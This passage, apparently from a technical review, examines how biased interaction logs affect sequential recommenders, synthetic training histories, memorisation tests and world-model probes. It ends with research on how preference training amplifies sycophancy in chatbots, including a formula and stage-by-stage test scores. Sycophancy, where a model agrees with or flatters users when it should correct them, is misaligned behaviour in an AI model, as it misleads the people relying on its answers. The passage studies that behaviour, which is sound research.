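Much of the useful information in the order may be which item came last. *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation* (2026) reports that shuffling everything except the last item hardly affects leading sequence models, while shuffling the whole history does. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) finds the same for SASRec on sparse datasets. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, shuffling all but the last item did some harm, but a full shuffle did much more. This fits with *Do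 Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?* (Petrov, Chandar and colleagues, 2026), in which simple methods based on pairs of items beat SASRec on four benchmarks. On MovieLens, the last film is a good clue both to what the site will list next and to what the user has in mind, so this finding doesn't settle the matter either.

A model may have overfitted to a biased history even if altering that history barely reduces its accuracy. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) reports that retraining language-model recommenders on shuffled histories barely changed their accuracy on unshuffled ones. These models evidently made little use of order, so they can't have learned much about the order in which a site presents items. They could still have learned which items the site showed most often, because shuffling doesn't change those counts.

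### Replacing the history

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, went further and replaced real histories with synthetic ones. They argue that biases in interaction logs have prevented language models from improving predictably at recommendation as they get more data. They therefore tried to keep what the logs reveal about users' tastes and remove the effects of the old recommender system.

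The team started from MerRec, a public log of 1.2 billion interactions between 2.6 million users and 65.7 million items on a marketplace where people sell to each other. They first looked for pairs of items that attract the same users. A pair's confidence is the share of the first item's users who also interacted with the second. Its lift is the confidence divided by the share of all users who interacted with the second item. In one example, the confidence is 4.9% and the lift is 652, so about one in 13,300 of all users interacted with the second item.

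The team then joined these pairs into a graph, with items as points and stronger associations as heavier links. To invent a user, a program starts at one item and moves at random along the links, favouring the heavier ones. The main text describes walks in which the next step depends on the current item and the one before it, but according to the appendix, the team selected a simpler version in which the next step depends only on the current item. This version had a 15% chance of stopping at each step and produced histories of eight items on average.

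Finally, the team wrote the associations, the invented histories and descriptions of the items as text. It then continued training Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on this text, mixed with an equal amount of general text.

Position can still affect the links that a random walk follows, although Zhang and colleagues describe the histories as free of position bias "by construction" because a walk has no page and no positions. Suppose the two-article news page also has an article C, and readers' clicks on the three articles are independent. Among readers who click C, 20% also click A and 15% also click B, because only half of them look at B. If the links are weighted by confidence, meaning these percentages, a walk that leaves C for A or B goes to A 57% of the time. If they were weighted by true appeal, 20% for A and 30% for B, it would go to A only 40% of the time. The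 invented readers therefore prefer A, as the real readers seem to in the log. Weighting by lift would treat A and B equally, which removes the effect of position but also B's real advantage.

Zhang and colleagues argue that combining many sessions makes the associations less vulnerable to position bias. Combining sessions reduces the influence of chance variation in individual sessions, but it doesn't remove an effect that biases every session in the same direction.

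They acknowledge that popularity bias remains, since popular items have heavier links. They report a Gini coefficient of about 0.64 for the synthetic histories and above 0.95 for real logs, which would mean that the synthetic histories distribute visits much more evenly across items. But 100,000 synthetic histories visit only about 180,000 items. If the other 65 million or so items in the catalogue were counted as having no visits, the coefficient would be above 0.99. The 0.64 must therefore describe only a small part of the catalogue, and a fair comparison would need to cover the same items in both logs.

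### What the synthetic histories improved

Zhang and colleagues trained SASRec and three similar models on either synthetic or real histories, then tested them on real interactions. All four models scored higher after training on synthetic histories, at every length of recommendation list. For lists of 100 items, SASRec's recall was 2.3 times its score after training on real histories.

This striking result is poor evidence that the synthetic data is less biased, because the test interactions come from the same marketplace as the log behind the graph. In a same-log test like this, removing the old system's influence could have lowered the score, as it would on the two-article page for a model with an accurate estimate of B's true appeal. The gain more likely comes from a better summary of the log. Each link combines the behaviour of many users, which helps when individual histories are short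 and noisy.

The comparison may also have put the real histories at a disadvantage. To match the synthetic data, the team removed from the real histories every item that the synthetic ones didn't cover, which left gaps in the real sequences. The test included only items that appeared in both training sets. The graph also used existing data about related items, which the models trained on real histories did not receive. The gain may still be real, but a fairer test would give both sets of models the same information.

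The language models were tested differently. Zhang and colleagues fitted their prediction error, or loss, to the formula

loss = L∞ + A × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and a larger α means that the rest shrinks faster. Such a formula is called a scaling law, and companies use it to predict whether more data or a bigger model is worth the cost. For user histories, α ranged from 0.45 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest. It was between 0.28 and 0.36 for associations between items, and lower still for item descriptions.

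A second formula, which covers both data and model size, implies that halving the part of the loss due to limited histories takes about 13 times as much data.

But the held-out histories in these tests were also random walks, so the models were getting better at predicting simulated users, whose choices follow a fixed table of links. Zhang and colleagues say that lower loss went with better recommendations on a private social media dataset, but they give no figures. A test in a live system was still under way.

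Even on synthetic histories, larger models did not always do better. The test closest to a new combination of items used walks over links that the models had not seen in training. On this test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 2.01, slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter model's 2.10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model memorised more of the histories, each of which it had seen about six times. When they repeated a small set of histories more often, performance on new ones began to worsen after roughly 16 repetitions for every model size, so cleaning the data did not prevent ordinary overfitting.

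### Whether biased logs had blocked scaling

Testing the claim that biased logs prevented scaling requires a control in which the same language models are trained on the original logs. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment. Their language-model comparisons change only the mixture of synthetic data, for example by leaving out the associations. They use real histories only with SASRec and the other small models, and they did not vary model size in that experiment.

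Zhang and colleagues' main evidence about real logs comes from a YouTube system. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted Google's Gemini models to recommend videos and trained four sizes on a week of viewing data, then tested them on the following day. The largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, did not beat the one that uses 900 million. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear symptom of training on biased data.

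He et al. give other reasons for the result. They had limited computing power and gave each model the same hardware, so the largest had to be trained on smaller batches of 3,584 examples, compared with 7,680 for the next size down. They had also guessed its learning rate from tests on the smaller model. By the end of training, it had seen only 57% of the training data, while the other three had each seen all of it at least once. Undertraining would explain the result without reference to bias.

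The rest of the YouTube study is hard to reconcile with the claim. For each model size, loss fell along a power law as training continued, though on the test day it eventually began to level off. The best model size also increased with the compute budget, up to 900 million parameters. All four sizes learned from the same platform's logs, so bias alone does not explain why scaling worked for three of them and failed for the fourth.

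Scaling laws of this kind had been reported before the Meta results. *RecGPT* (2025) reported a power law for a recommendation model about a year earlier, and *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) had fitted one to recommenders built on the same Qwen3 family. The OpenOneRec report calls its formula an initial exploration, partly because its models had already learned a great deal from general text.

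Smooth scaling would not show that a log is unbiased. With more page views, the two-article model predicts clicks better but still ranks the articles in the wrong order, and a scaling law could fit that improvement very well. To find out whether synthetic histories remove bias, researchers would have to train one copy of a language model on real histories and another on synthetic ones, then compare the two on randomly shown items, such as KuaiRand's videos.

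### Content first, history later

Researchers can also keep the log intact and change only when the model uses each part of it. *Representation Curriculum* (Ebrahimzadeh, Baharlouei and Bagherjeiran, 2026) divides a ranking model's inputs into two groups. Content features, such as an item's description and price, are available before anyone has seen the item. History features, such as its past click rate, depend on how often the old system showed it.

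If a model gets both history and content features from the start, the history features can keep it from learning much from the content. A common training method takes two items and trains the model to score the better one higher. The strength of each correction is proportional to σ(−g), where σ is the sigmoid function and g is the better item's current lead in score. With no lead, σ(−g) is 0.5. If past clicks quickly produce a lead of 4, it falls to 0.018, making the correction about 28 times weaker. This leaves little training signal for the content features, even though the model will need them for new items.

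Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues therefore train on content features alone, then add the history features. In the second stage, a penalty discourages the model from changing the predictions it would make from content alone. For a linear model with one content feature, the weight on that feature ends up at

w = w_joint + (μ / (a + μ)) × (w_content − w_joint)

Here w_joint is the weight from ordinary training on everything, w_content is the weight from content alone, μ is the strength of the penalty, and a depends on how much the content adds once the history is known. Raising μ moves the model's weight smoothly from w_joint to w_content.

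The experiment used MovieLens data to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. Each score is again the chance of ranking a film the user liked above one they didn't. The second test left out the history features to imitate films that nobody had rated yet.

| Training | Ordinary test | History features removed |
|---|---|---|
| All features from the start | 0.678 | 0.580 |
| Content first, no penalty | 0.669 | 0.620 |
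| Content first, with penalty | 0.664 | 0.661 |

Changing the training order recovered about half of the loss on the second test, and the penalty recovered the other half. So how much a model relies on past exposure depends on both the log and how training proceeds.

The second test is narrower than a policy-shift test, though, because it removes inputs that the first model had learned to expect, while the ratings used to judge the predictions still come from the same site. A model that used only content scored 0.662, so a company could match the combined model on completely new films by using a separate content-only model for them. The combined model is more useful for films with a little history, where relying only on content or mainly on history isn't ideal. It doesn't correct bias in the responses themselves. If the old system showed comedies mainly to people who love them, even a content-only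 model will overrate comedies for everyone else.

The effect was much smaller on Web10K, a search dataset with graded documents, where three of the 136 features describe users' past behaviour. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues used a model of 2,000 decision trees and withheld those three features from the first 1,000. The most important of the three fell from first to fourteenth in importance, partly because half of the trees couldn't use it. Yet the ranking score for documents with no recorded viewing time rose only from 0.4049 to 0.4076, and the overall score fell from 0.4456 to 0.4441. Heavy reliance on a history feature therefore doesn't prove serious harm. Hiding random features during training, a common way to stop a model from depending on any one of them, had even less effect on documents with no recorded viewing time.

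Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also ran a live test of about two weeks on sponsored search results at a large online marketplace, withholding one strong history feature during the first stage. Items with no past purchases appeared 0.33% more often, and recent listings among them 0.50% more often. The number of items that sold within a set period rose by 2.25%, and by 4.35% for new sellers, while total transactions and revenue did not change noticeably. But items that had never appeared in search results gained no exposure. The researchers suggest that the other history features, which stayed in the model throughout, may have limited the effect on these items.

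## Tests of whether a model has memorised or generalised

Researchers can also keep the training history unchanged and test how far a model's predictions go beyond the records in it. They can group the test results by what the training data contained, or train the model on small new tasks and see what existing knowledge it uses.

### Splitting the test cases

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, sort test cases by whether a model could get them right by repeating something from its training data. Each case is a user's history and the item that came next (the target). A case counts as memorisation if the target directly follows the last item of that history in the training data, even in another user's history. It counts as generalisation if the target never directly follows that item in the training data, but a model could infer this step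 from other steps there.

Suppose a customer of a camping shop has bought boots and then a tent, and her next purchase is a stove. The type of case depends on what the training histories contain:

| Type of case | Purchases in the training histories |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | A tent, directly followed by a stove |
| Symmetry | A stove, directly followed by a tent |
| Transitivity | A tent followed by a lamp, and a lamp followed by a stove |
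| Second-order symmetry | A lamp followed by a tent, and a lamp followed by a stove |
| Substitutability | Boots, then a lamp, then a stove |

In the substitutability example, the model has to predict the stove from the boots, two steps earlier, and not from the tent. Second-order symmetry also covers two other ways of linking the tent and the stove through a third item. Ding and colleagues apply the rules to steps from any of the four items before the target, so a case can fit several types of generalisation. They leave the remaining cases uncategorised.

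An analyst can repeat the test without retraining the model. They hold out the last item of each user's history, list the steps in the training histories, and look up each test case in that list.

Ding and colleagues used the split to compare SASRec, the sequence model from the shuffling experiments, with a newer model, TIGER. SASRec gives every item its own identifier, while TIGER gives each item a code that partly overlaps the codes of similar items. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the target is nearer the top of the model's list of ten. The first five datasets come from Amazon, and Steam is a video game shop.

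| Dataset | Memorisation: share of cases | SASRec | TIGER | Generalisation: share of cases | SASRec | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 5.1% | 0.2816 | 0.1656 | 84.7% | 0.0128 | 0.0179 |
| Beauty | 8.6% | 0.3793 | 0.2456 | 81.3% | 0.0134 | 0.0210 |
| Science | 4.0% | 0.2452 | 0.2348 | 84.2% | 0.0132 | 0.0177 |
| Music | 6.9% | 0.1973 | 0.2020 | 89.8% | 0.0173 | 0.0205 |
| Office | 4.4% | 0.2405 | 0.2719 | 86.3% | 0.0097 | 0.0154 |
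| Steam | 37.4% | 0.3855 | 0.3885 | 61.5% | 0.0133 | 0.0157 |
| Yelp | 4.2% | 0.2487 | 0.1402 | 92.8% | 0.0233 | 0.0213 |

On Sports, TIGER scored 41% lower than SASRec on memorisation cases and 40% higher on generalisation cases. The pattern was the same on Beauty and weaker on Science. But on memorisation cases, TIGER slightly beat SASRec on Music and Steam and clearly beat it on Office. On Yelp, TIGER did worse on both kinds of case. The evidence that TIGER generalises better is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it memorises worse.

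In absolute terms, TIGER's loss on Sports is much larger than its gain. It scored 0.116 lower than SASRec on memorisation cases and only 0.005 higher on generalisation cases. Memorisation cases make up 5% of that test but supply 57% of SASRec's overall score, and on Steam they supply about 95%, so the overall score mainly reflects how well a model memorises. This is why SASRec has the higher overall score on Sports, 0.0253 against 0.0237, although TIGER does better on generalisation cases, which make up 85% of the test.

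The generalisation group is also very broad, because one popular lamp can link hundreds of other items. Many of its cases are close to unpredictable. On Sports, TIGER scored 0.0963 on cases it could solve by reversing a single direct step, 0.0499 when it had to join two steps starting from the last item, and 0.0023 when the chain had to start four items back. A low average on this group is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot generalise.

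### Semantic IDs

TIGER's codes, called semantic IDs, are short sequences of tokens that describe an item from coarse to fine, so two tents might have the codes 12-7-201 and 12-7-88. Ding and colleagues used three tokens with 256 possible values each, and a fourth to separate items that share the first three. TIGER recommends an item by predicting its tokens one after another.

A step between two items can therefore be new even though the training data contains the same step between their opening tokens. If customers often go from tents to stoves, TIGER can learn the step from 12-7, the opening tokens of tents, to the opening tokens of stoves, then apply it to a tent that nobody in the training data bought before a stove. Ding and colleagues conclude that what looks like generalisation over items is often memorisation of shared tokens. In more than 99% of test cases, the training data contains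 a step whose two items have the same first tokens as the corresponding items in the test case. Among symmetry, transitivity and second-order symmetry cases, on average more than 5% match a training step on the first three tokens of both items.

The 99% figure means little because the Sports training data has about 190,000 direct steps but only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of first tokens, so most pairs would occur somewhere even if the tokens were arbitrary. TIGER's lead over SASRec grew with the number of matching token steps in the training data and with the length of the match, which is more informative.

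The best evidence for the effect of shared tokens comes from an experiment that changed only the codes, because SASRec and TIGER differ in other ways too. When each token has fewer possible values, more items have to share tokens. For codes of four tokens, cutting the number of values from 1,024 to 64 raised the proportion of cases with a longest match of two or three tokens from 22% to 54%. Averaged over codes of different lengths, the smaller set of values improved generalisation by 10.24% and worsened memorisation by 7.62%.

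Sharing tokens makes it harder to learn exact pairs. If customers usually buy one particular stove after one particular tent, SASRec can learn that pair directly, whereas TIGER spreads its predictions over every stove with the same opening tokens. The two models complement each other, and mixing their predictions in fixed proportions raised the overall score on Sports to 0.0291. Ding and colleagues also tried giving SASRec more weight when it was more confident, but this only raised the score to 0.0296.

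Large platforms already use codes of this kind. According to *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou has widely deployed models that represent each item as a sequence of tokens, in services including short videos, live streams, adverts and shopping.

Whether reusing shared tokens counts as memorisation depends partly on how the word is defined. A model that has learned that people buy stoves after tents, and applies this to a new tent, has learned something useful. But the tokens do not separate customers' habits from the shop's influence on them. If the shop advertises stoves on every tent's page, the token pattern includes the effect of those adverts, and TIGER will extend it to tents whose pages never carried one.

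### Measuring reliance on observed successors

The split classifies test cases but doesn't show what a model recommends when it gets them wrong. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the recommendations of language models fine-tuned to predict a user's next item. Such models have already learned from a great deal of text, so one might expect them to depend less on the exact sequences in a log.

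Kim and colleagues use the term one-hop memorisation for a model's reliance on items that directly followed the user's past items in the training histories. To measure it, the analyst takes each item and lists every item that directly followed it in training, including repeats. The analyst then pools the lists for all the items in a test user's history and keeps the 50 most frequent successors. The measure is the share of the model's top five recommendations that are among those 50.

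A version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters was fine-tuned on three Amazon datasets, using either semantic IDs for the items or IDs made of keywords, such as "cycling, bicycle-parts, saddles, fixed-gear". It relied on observed successors more than TIGER did on every dataset and with both kinds of ID. Language models from the Llama and Phi families also relied on them more than TIGER did on the Beauty data. In a separate comparison on the Toys data, SASRec relied on them most.

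Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues tried a smaller language model, a penalty on large parameters, and fewer rounds of training, but none reduced the reliance without making the recommendations worse. They also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but 94% of its outputs were invalid, so the result isn't evidence about memorisation. They found no clear relation between reliance and model size, even when they enlarged TIGER to 1.4 billion parameters.

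Pretraining on text may contribute to the reliance on observed successors. A language model of the same design and size that started from random parameters relied on them much less, closer to TIGER's level. About 99% of its outputs were real items, as with the pretrained model, so invalid recommendations don't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues don't claim that pretraining causes the reliance. The randomly initialised model may have learned less from the same purchases and so had fewer successors to repeat. Comparing pretrained and randomly initialised models of equal accuracy would help settle this.

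A model that relies heavily on successors does not necessarily generalise poorly. Kim and colleagues divided users by whether the target was among their 50 successors. On Toys, the language model beat TIGER in both groups, despite relying more on successors. In five of the six combinations of dataset and ID, its percentage lead was larger for users whose target was on the list, and this trend broadly held among targets of similar popularity.

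The measure also has no correct value, because a good model should recommend many common successors if most customers really do go on to buy one. Kim and colleagues add that the measure can't distinguish a model that recalls particular histories from one that has learned a recurring pattern.

### Training on wider relations

Their remedy trains the language model on two extra tasks alongside next-item prediction. Given an item, the model must list the items that most often appear within five places of it in users' histories, and the items with the most similar descriptions.

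This reduced the reliance on observed successors and raised recall in the top five by an average of 21% across the three datasets. Averaged over datasets and both kinds of ID, the gain was 40% for users whose target was not among their observed successors and 16% for the rest. The first group started from lower scores, so the same absolute improvement gives a larger percentage, but the extra tasks clearly helped these users.

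The gain from the extra tasks depended on their content. On Toys, recall was 0.0634 without them and 0.0780 with them, but training on random lists of items lowered it to 0.0539. Using only the lists based on descriptions gave 0.0745, about three quarters of the gain. The share was also about three quarters on Sports, and about half on Beauty. Much of the improvement therefore came from text, which did not depend on which items the old system showed.

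The lists based on users' histories have no such protection, because a window of five places catches items that the site listed together as well as those that people want together. On MovieLens-1M, an older set of film ratings, the remedy raised recall by 46%, from 0.1005 to 0.1464. On Yelp, recall barely changed, from 0.0490 to 0.0496. Fan and colleagues found that a later version of the MovieLens site largely determined the order in which people rated films. If the older site did too, some of the gain on MovieLens-1M may come from learning which films appeared on the same page.

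### New combinations under an old policy

Both tests score a model against what users did next on the same platform. They can show that the model handles new combinations of items, but not that it would still work if the platform changed which items it presents to users.

In the camping shop that advertises stoves with tents, many customers in the training and test data will buy a stove after a tent. SASRec can score well by memorising these pairs, and TIGER can do so by extending the pattern to new tents. If the shop removes the adverts, both models may overestimate the demand for stoves, even though TIGER's correct predictions count as generalisation under the split.

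*BPL* (2025) calls a test on users' later behaviour "factual" and a test of unbiased predictions "counterfactual". It recommends models that do well on both, because factual performance relates directly to revenue and counterfactual performance to users' long-term satisfaction.

The split would be more informative on randomly shown items. For each video inserted at random in KuaiRand, an analyst could check whether the ordinary log contains a step to it from the video the user had just watched. If a model predicted responses to familiar steps well in the ordinary feed but poorly among the random insertions, while its accuracy on unfamiliar steps changed little, that would suggest that the familiar steps largely reflected the recommender's choices.

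Kim and colleagues stress that memorisation is not bad in itself. Where behaviour repeats, a model that repeats it will often be right, and on Sports, SASRec scored 22 times as high on memorisation cases as on generalisation cases. Trying to suppress repetition can lower recall. When Kim and colleagues removed direct successors from the lists based on users' histories, recall in the top ten fell from 0.1097 to 0.1022 on Toys and from 0.1011 to 0.0961 on Beauty.

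The strength of this defence depends on why the behaviour repeats. People who play albums in order may well keep doing so under a different recommender, but people who bought a stove because of an advert may not buy one without it. Neither the shuffling tests nor a count of steps can distinguish behaviour that would persist from behaviour that depends on the recommender or advert.

### The inductive bias probe

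In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a trained model without scoring it on logged behaviour. They teach it small new tasks and examine how it extends them to unfamiliar inputs. This probes the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others from few examples. If the model has learned the real structure behind its training data, it should use that structure in the new tasks.

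The analyst must first specify the structure, which Vafa and colleagues call a world model, by assigning a state to every input. In their simplest example, an agent starts at the first of five positions on a line. The input is a sequence of moves, and the state is the agent's position after those moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to the second position, so they have the same state.

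The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
3. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Calculate how often two sequences with the same state get the same prediction, and how often two with different states get different predictions.

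Vafa and colleagues rescale both results so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both tests are needed because a model that predicts 1 for every input does perfectly on the first and fails the second.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict legal moves on the line without error, but on the probe it scored only 0.483 for treating equal states alike and 0.677 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. In Othello, a board game where the state is the position on the board, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were 0.703 and 0.624. The models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves, since knowing those moves is enough to predict a legal one.

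The probe can miss useful knowledge, though. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored better than the pretrained one on both measures, at 0.708 and 0.843. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both versions to judge which colour had more tiles, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that its probe scores did not reflect.

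### Planets and forces

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's account, they fine-tuned it to predict random linear functions of a system's state, defined as the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

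They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true states, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

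Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute what this failure means, arguing in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge that the probe is supposed to measure. They repeated the force experiment but left the model unchanged and trained only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal values. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout of the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the model's processing had made the force much easier to recover.

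They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. Training on this data weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance. This explanation fits the part of the original study that used only our solar system. It doesn't explain the five false formulas, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on about 9,000 simulated systems with stars of varied mass.

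A linear readout shows that information is present in a model, while the probe shows whether the model uses that information when learning from a few examples. An engineer who plans to fine-tune a model for a new task needs to know the latter.

Fine-tuning can also hide a model's failure to learn during pretraining. Internò and colleagues tested models trained on simulations of exploding stars, which the models had not learned to predict well. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning cut this to 18% because the model learned to predict the energy during the test. Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, helps to detect this.

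In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated descriptions of them, much as SASRec does with items. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the descriptions of neighbouring bins only partly reflected their closeness. A model can hardly work out distances or forces without an accurate map of positions.

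Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates from simpler simulations with one planet. When a model could use only the last two positions, a linear readout explained 99.9% of the variation in the force. With 100 positions, the readout explained about 90% of that variation but 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions. The model with the longer history had learned something like Kepler's account, and it predicted future positions more accurately.

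A model that fails a probe for one structure may therefore have learned a different one that also describes the data correctly, as ellipses do for these orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model would work in situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

### What it would take to probe an interaction log

Neither follow-up applies the probe to interaction logs. To do so, an analyst would first have to decide what the state is, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method. For a recommender, a natural choice is how much the user likes each item, regardless of what the old system showed her.

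Real logs don't contain that information, so the first tests would need simulated users. Krause and Oosterhuis have simulated users whose preferences stay fixed while their exposure changes. An analyst could produce two histories for the same user under different logging policies, then fine-tune copies of a recommender on small tasks that depend only on her tastes, such as whether she prefers comedies to dramas. The model's answers for the two histories would usually match if it had learned her tastes, and would often differ if it had learned the logging policy's effects.

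The analyst would also have to check that the histories contain enough information to identify the state. On the two-article news page, article B gets a 15% click rate if it appeals to 30% of readers and half of them look at it, or if it appeals to 15% and everyone looks. Both states produce the same records, so no model could distinguish them. A low score would then reflect missing information in the log, and the analyst would need data from some pages with the articles swapped before attributing the low score to the model.

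With real people, responses to randomly shown items could stand in for the true state, but each user would need many of them. Even KuaiRand has too few per user to give more than a rough picture of anyone's tastes. Because fine-tuning can both erase and create knowledge, the analyst should also run a linear readout on the model before fine-tuning and repeat the probe on an untrained model.

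## Language models trained on human reactions

Companies train new models on chatbot logs, which record a model's replies and people's reactions to them. These logs have the same problem as other interaction histories, because a reaction depends on who is reacting and which replies the old model produced, as well as on the quality of the reply. The best-studied result is sycophancy, where a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them.

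### From reactions to a training signal

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of a text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on requests paired with good replies. Preference training then makes it favour the replies that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer.

Preference training mostly uses comparisons, in which a judge sees two replies to the same request and picks one. A reward model learns a score r for each reply, so that

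P(reply 1 beats reply 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the sigmoid function. If judges pick the first reply 75% of the time, its score must be ln(75/25) ≈ 1.1 higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. After perfect training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βr)

where β is the strength of the training. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

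A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, and developers can add it to the reward. Ordinary conversation also contains reactions, but a program has to find them. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found praise in only 1.25% of WildChat messages, because satisfied users often just leave. Silence is therefore as ambiguous as a missing click. Estimates also depend on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues include refinements of a request, and they classify about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts with feedback, twice the share with explicit feedback in *WildReward*.

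Some reactions are wrong. *WildReward* describes users who complained when the model had correctly refused a request. People also react to advice before it has had time to succeed or fail. When another model judges the replies instead, it tends to prefer longer ones, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models. The developers therefore filtered the chat data so that the two replies in each pair differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

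Comparisons also cover only the replies that judges saw. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the formula for turning wins into scores is reliable only if the comparisons connect all the competitors in one network. Click models have the same requirement for positions on a page.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider requests that reveal a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share of agreeing replies before preference training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies and m₀ the average over correcting ones. They prove that perfect training changes the share of agreeing replies by

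p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement therefore rises if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting reply, and β = 1. A model that agreed 30% of the time before preference training will agree 54% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. Preference training can greatly strengthen a habit learned in earlier stages, but it has little effect if the model almost never showed that habit.

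In a mixed pair, one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The condition on the data uses the log-odds that judges pick the agreeing reply, averaged over all mixed pairs. When the formula for wins can fit the judges' choices, a positive average means that the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher mean score and that weak preference training will increase agreement. When the formula can't fit them, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

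Training can reduce agreement even when judges prefer agreeing replies in most comparisons. Suppose a model has one correcting reply and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Judges pick each of nine agreeing replies over the correction 60% of the time, but they pick the tenth, which is extremely servile, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. However, the agreeing replies' average log-odds against the correction are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so their mean score is lower than the correction's, and very weak training would slightly reduce agreement. At β = 1, training instead increases agreement from 50% to 57%, because it has almost eliminated the servile reply, which can no longer pull the average down any further.

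Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents any increase. It subtracts (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing reply, or about 0.30 in this example. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with the reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

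They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic after preference training than before it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the size.

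### When sycophancy appears in training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They chose three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three tests on every copy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often its advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

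| Test | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
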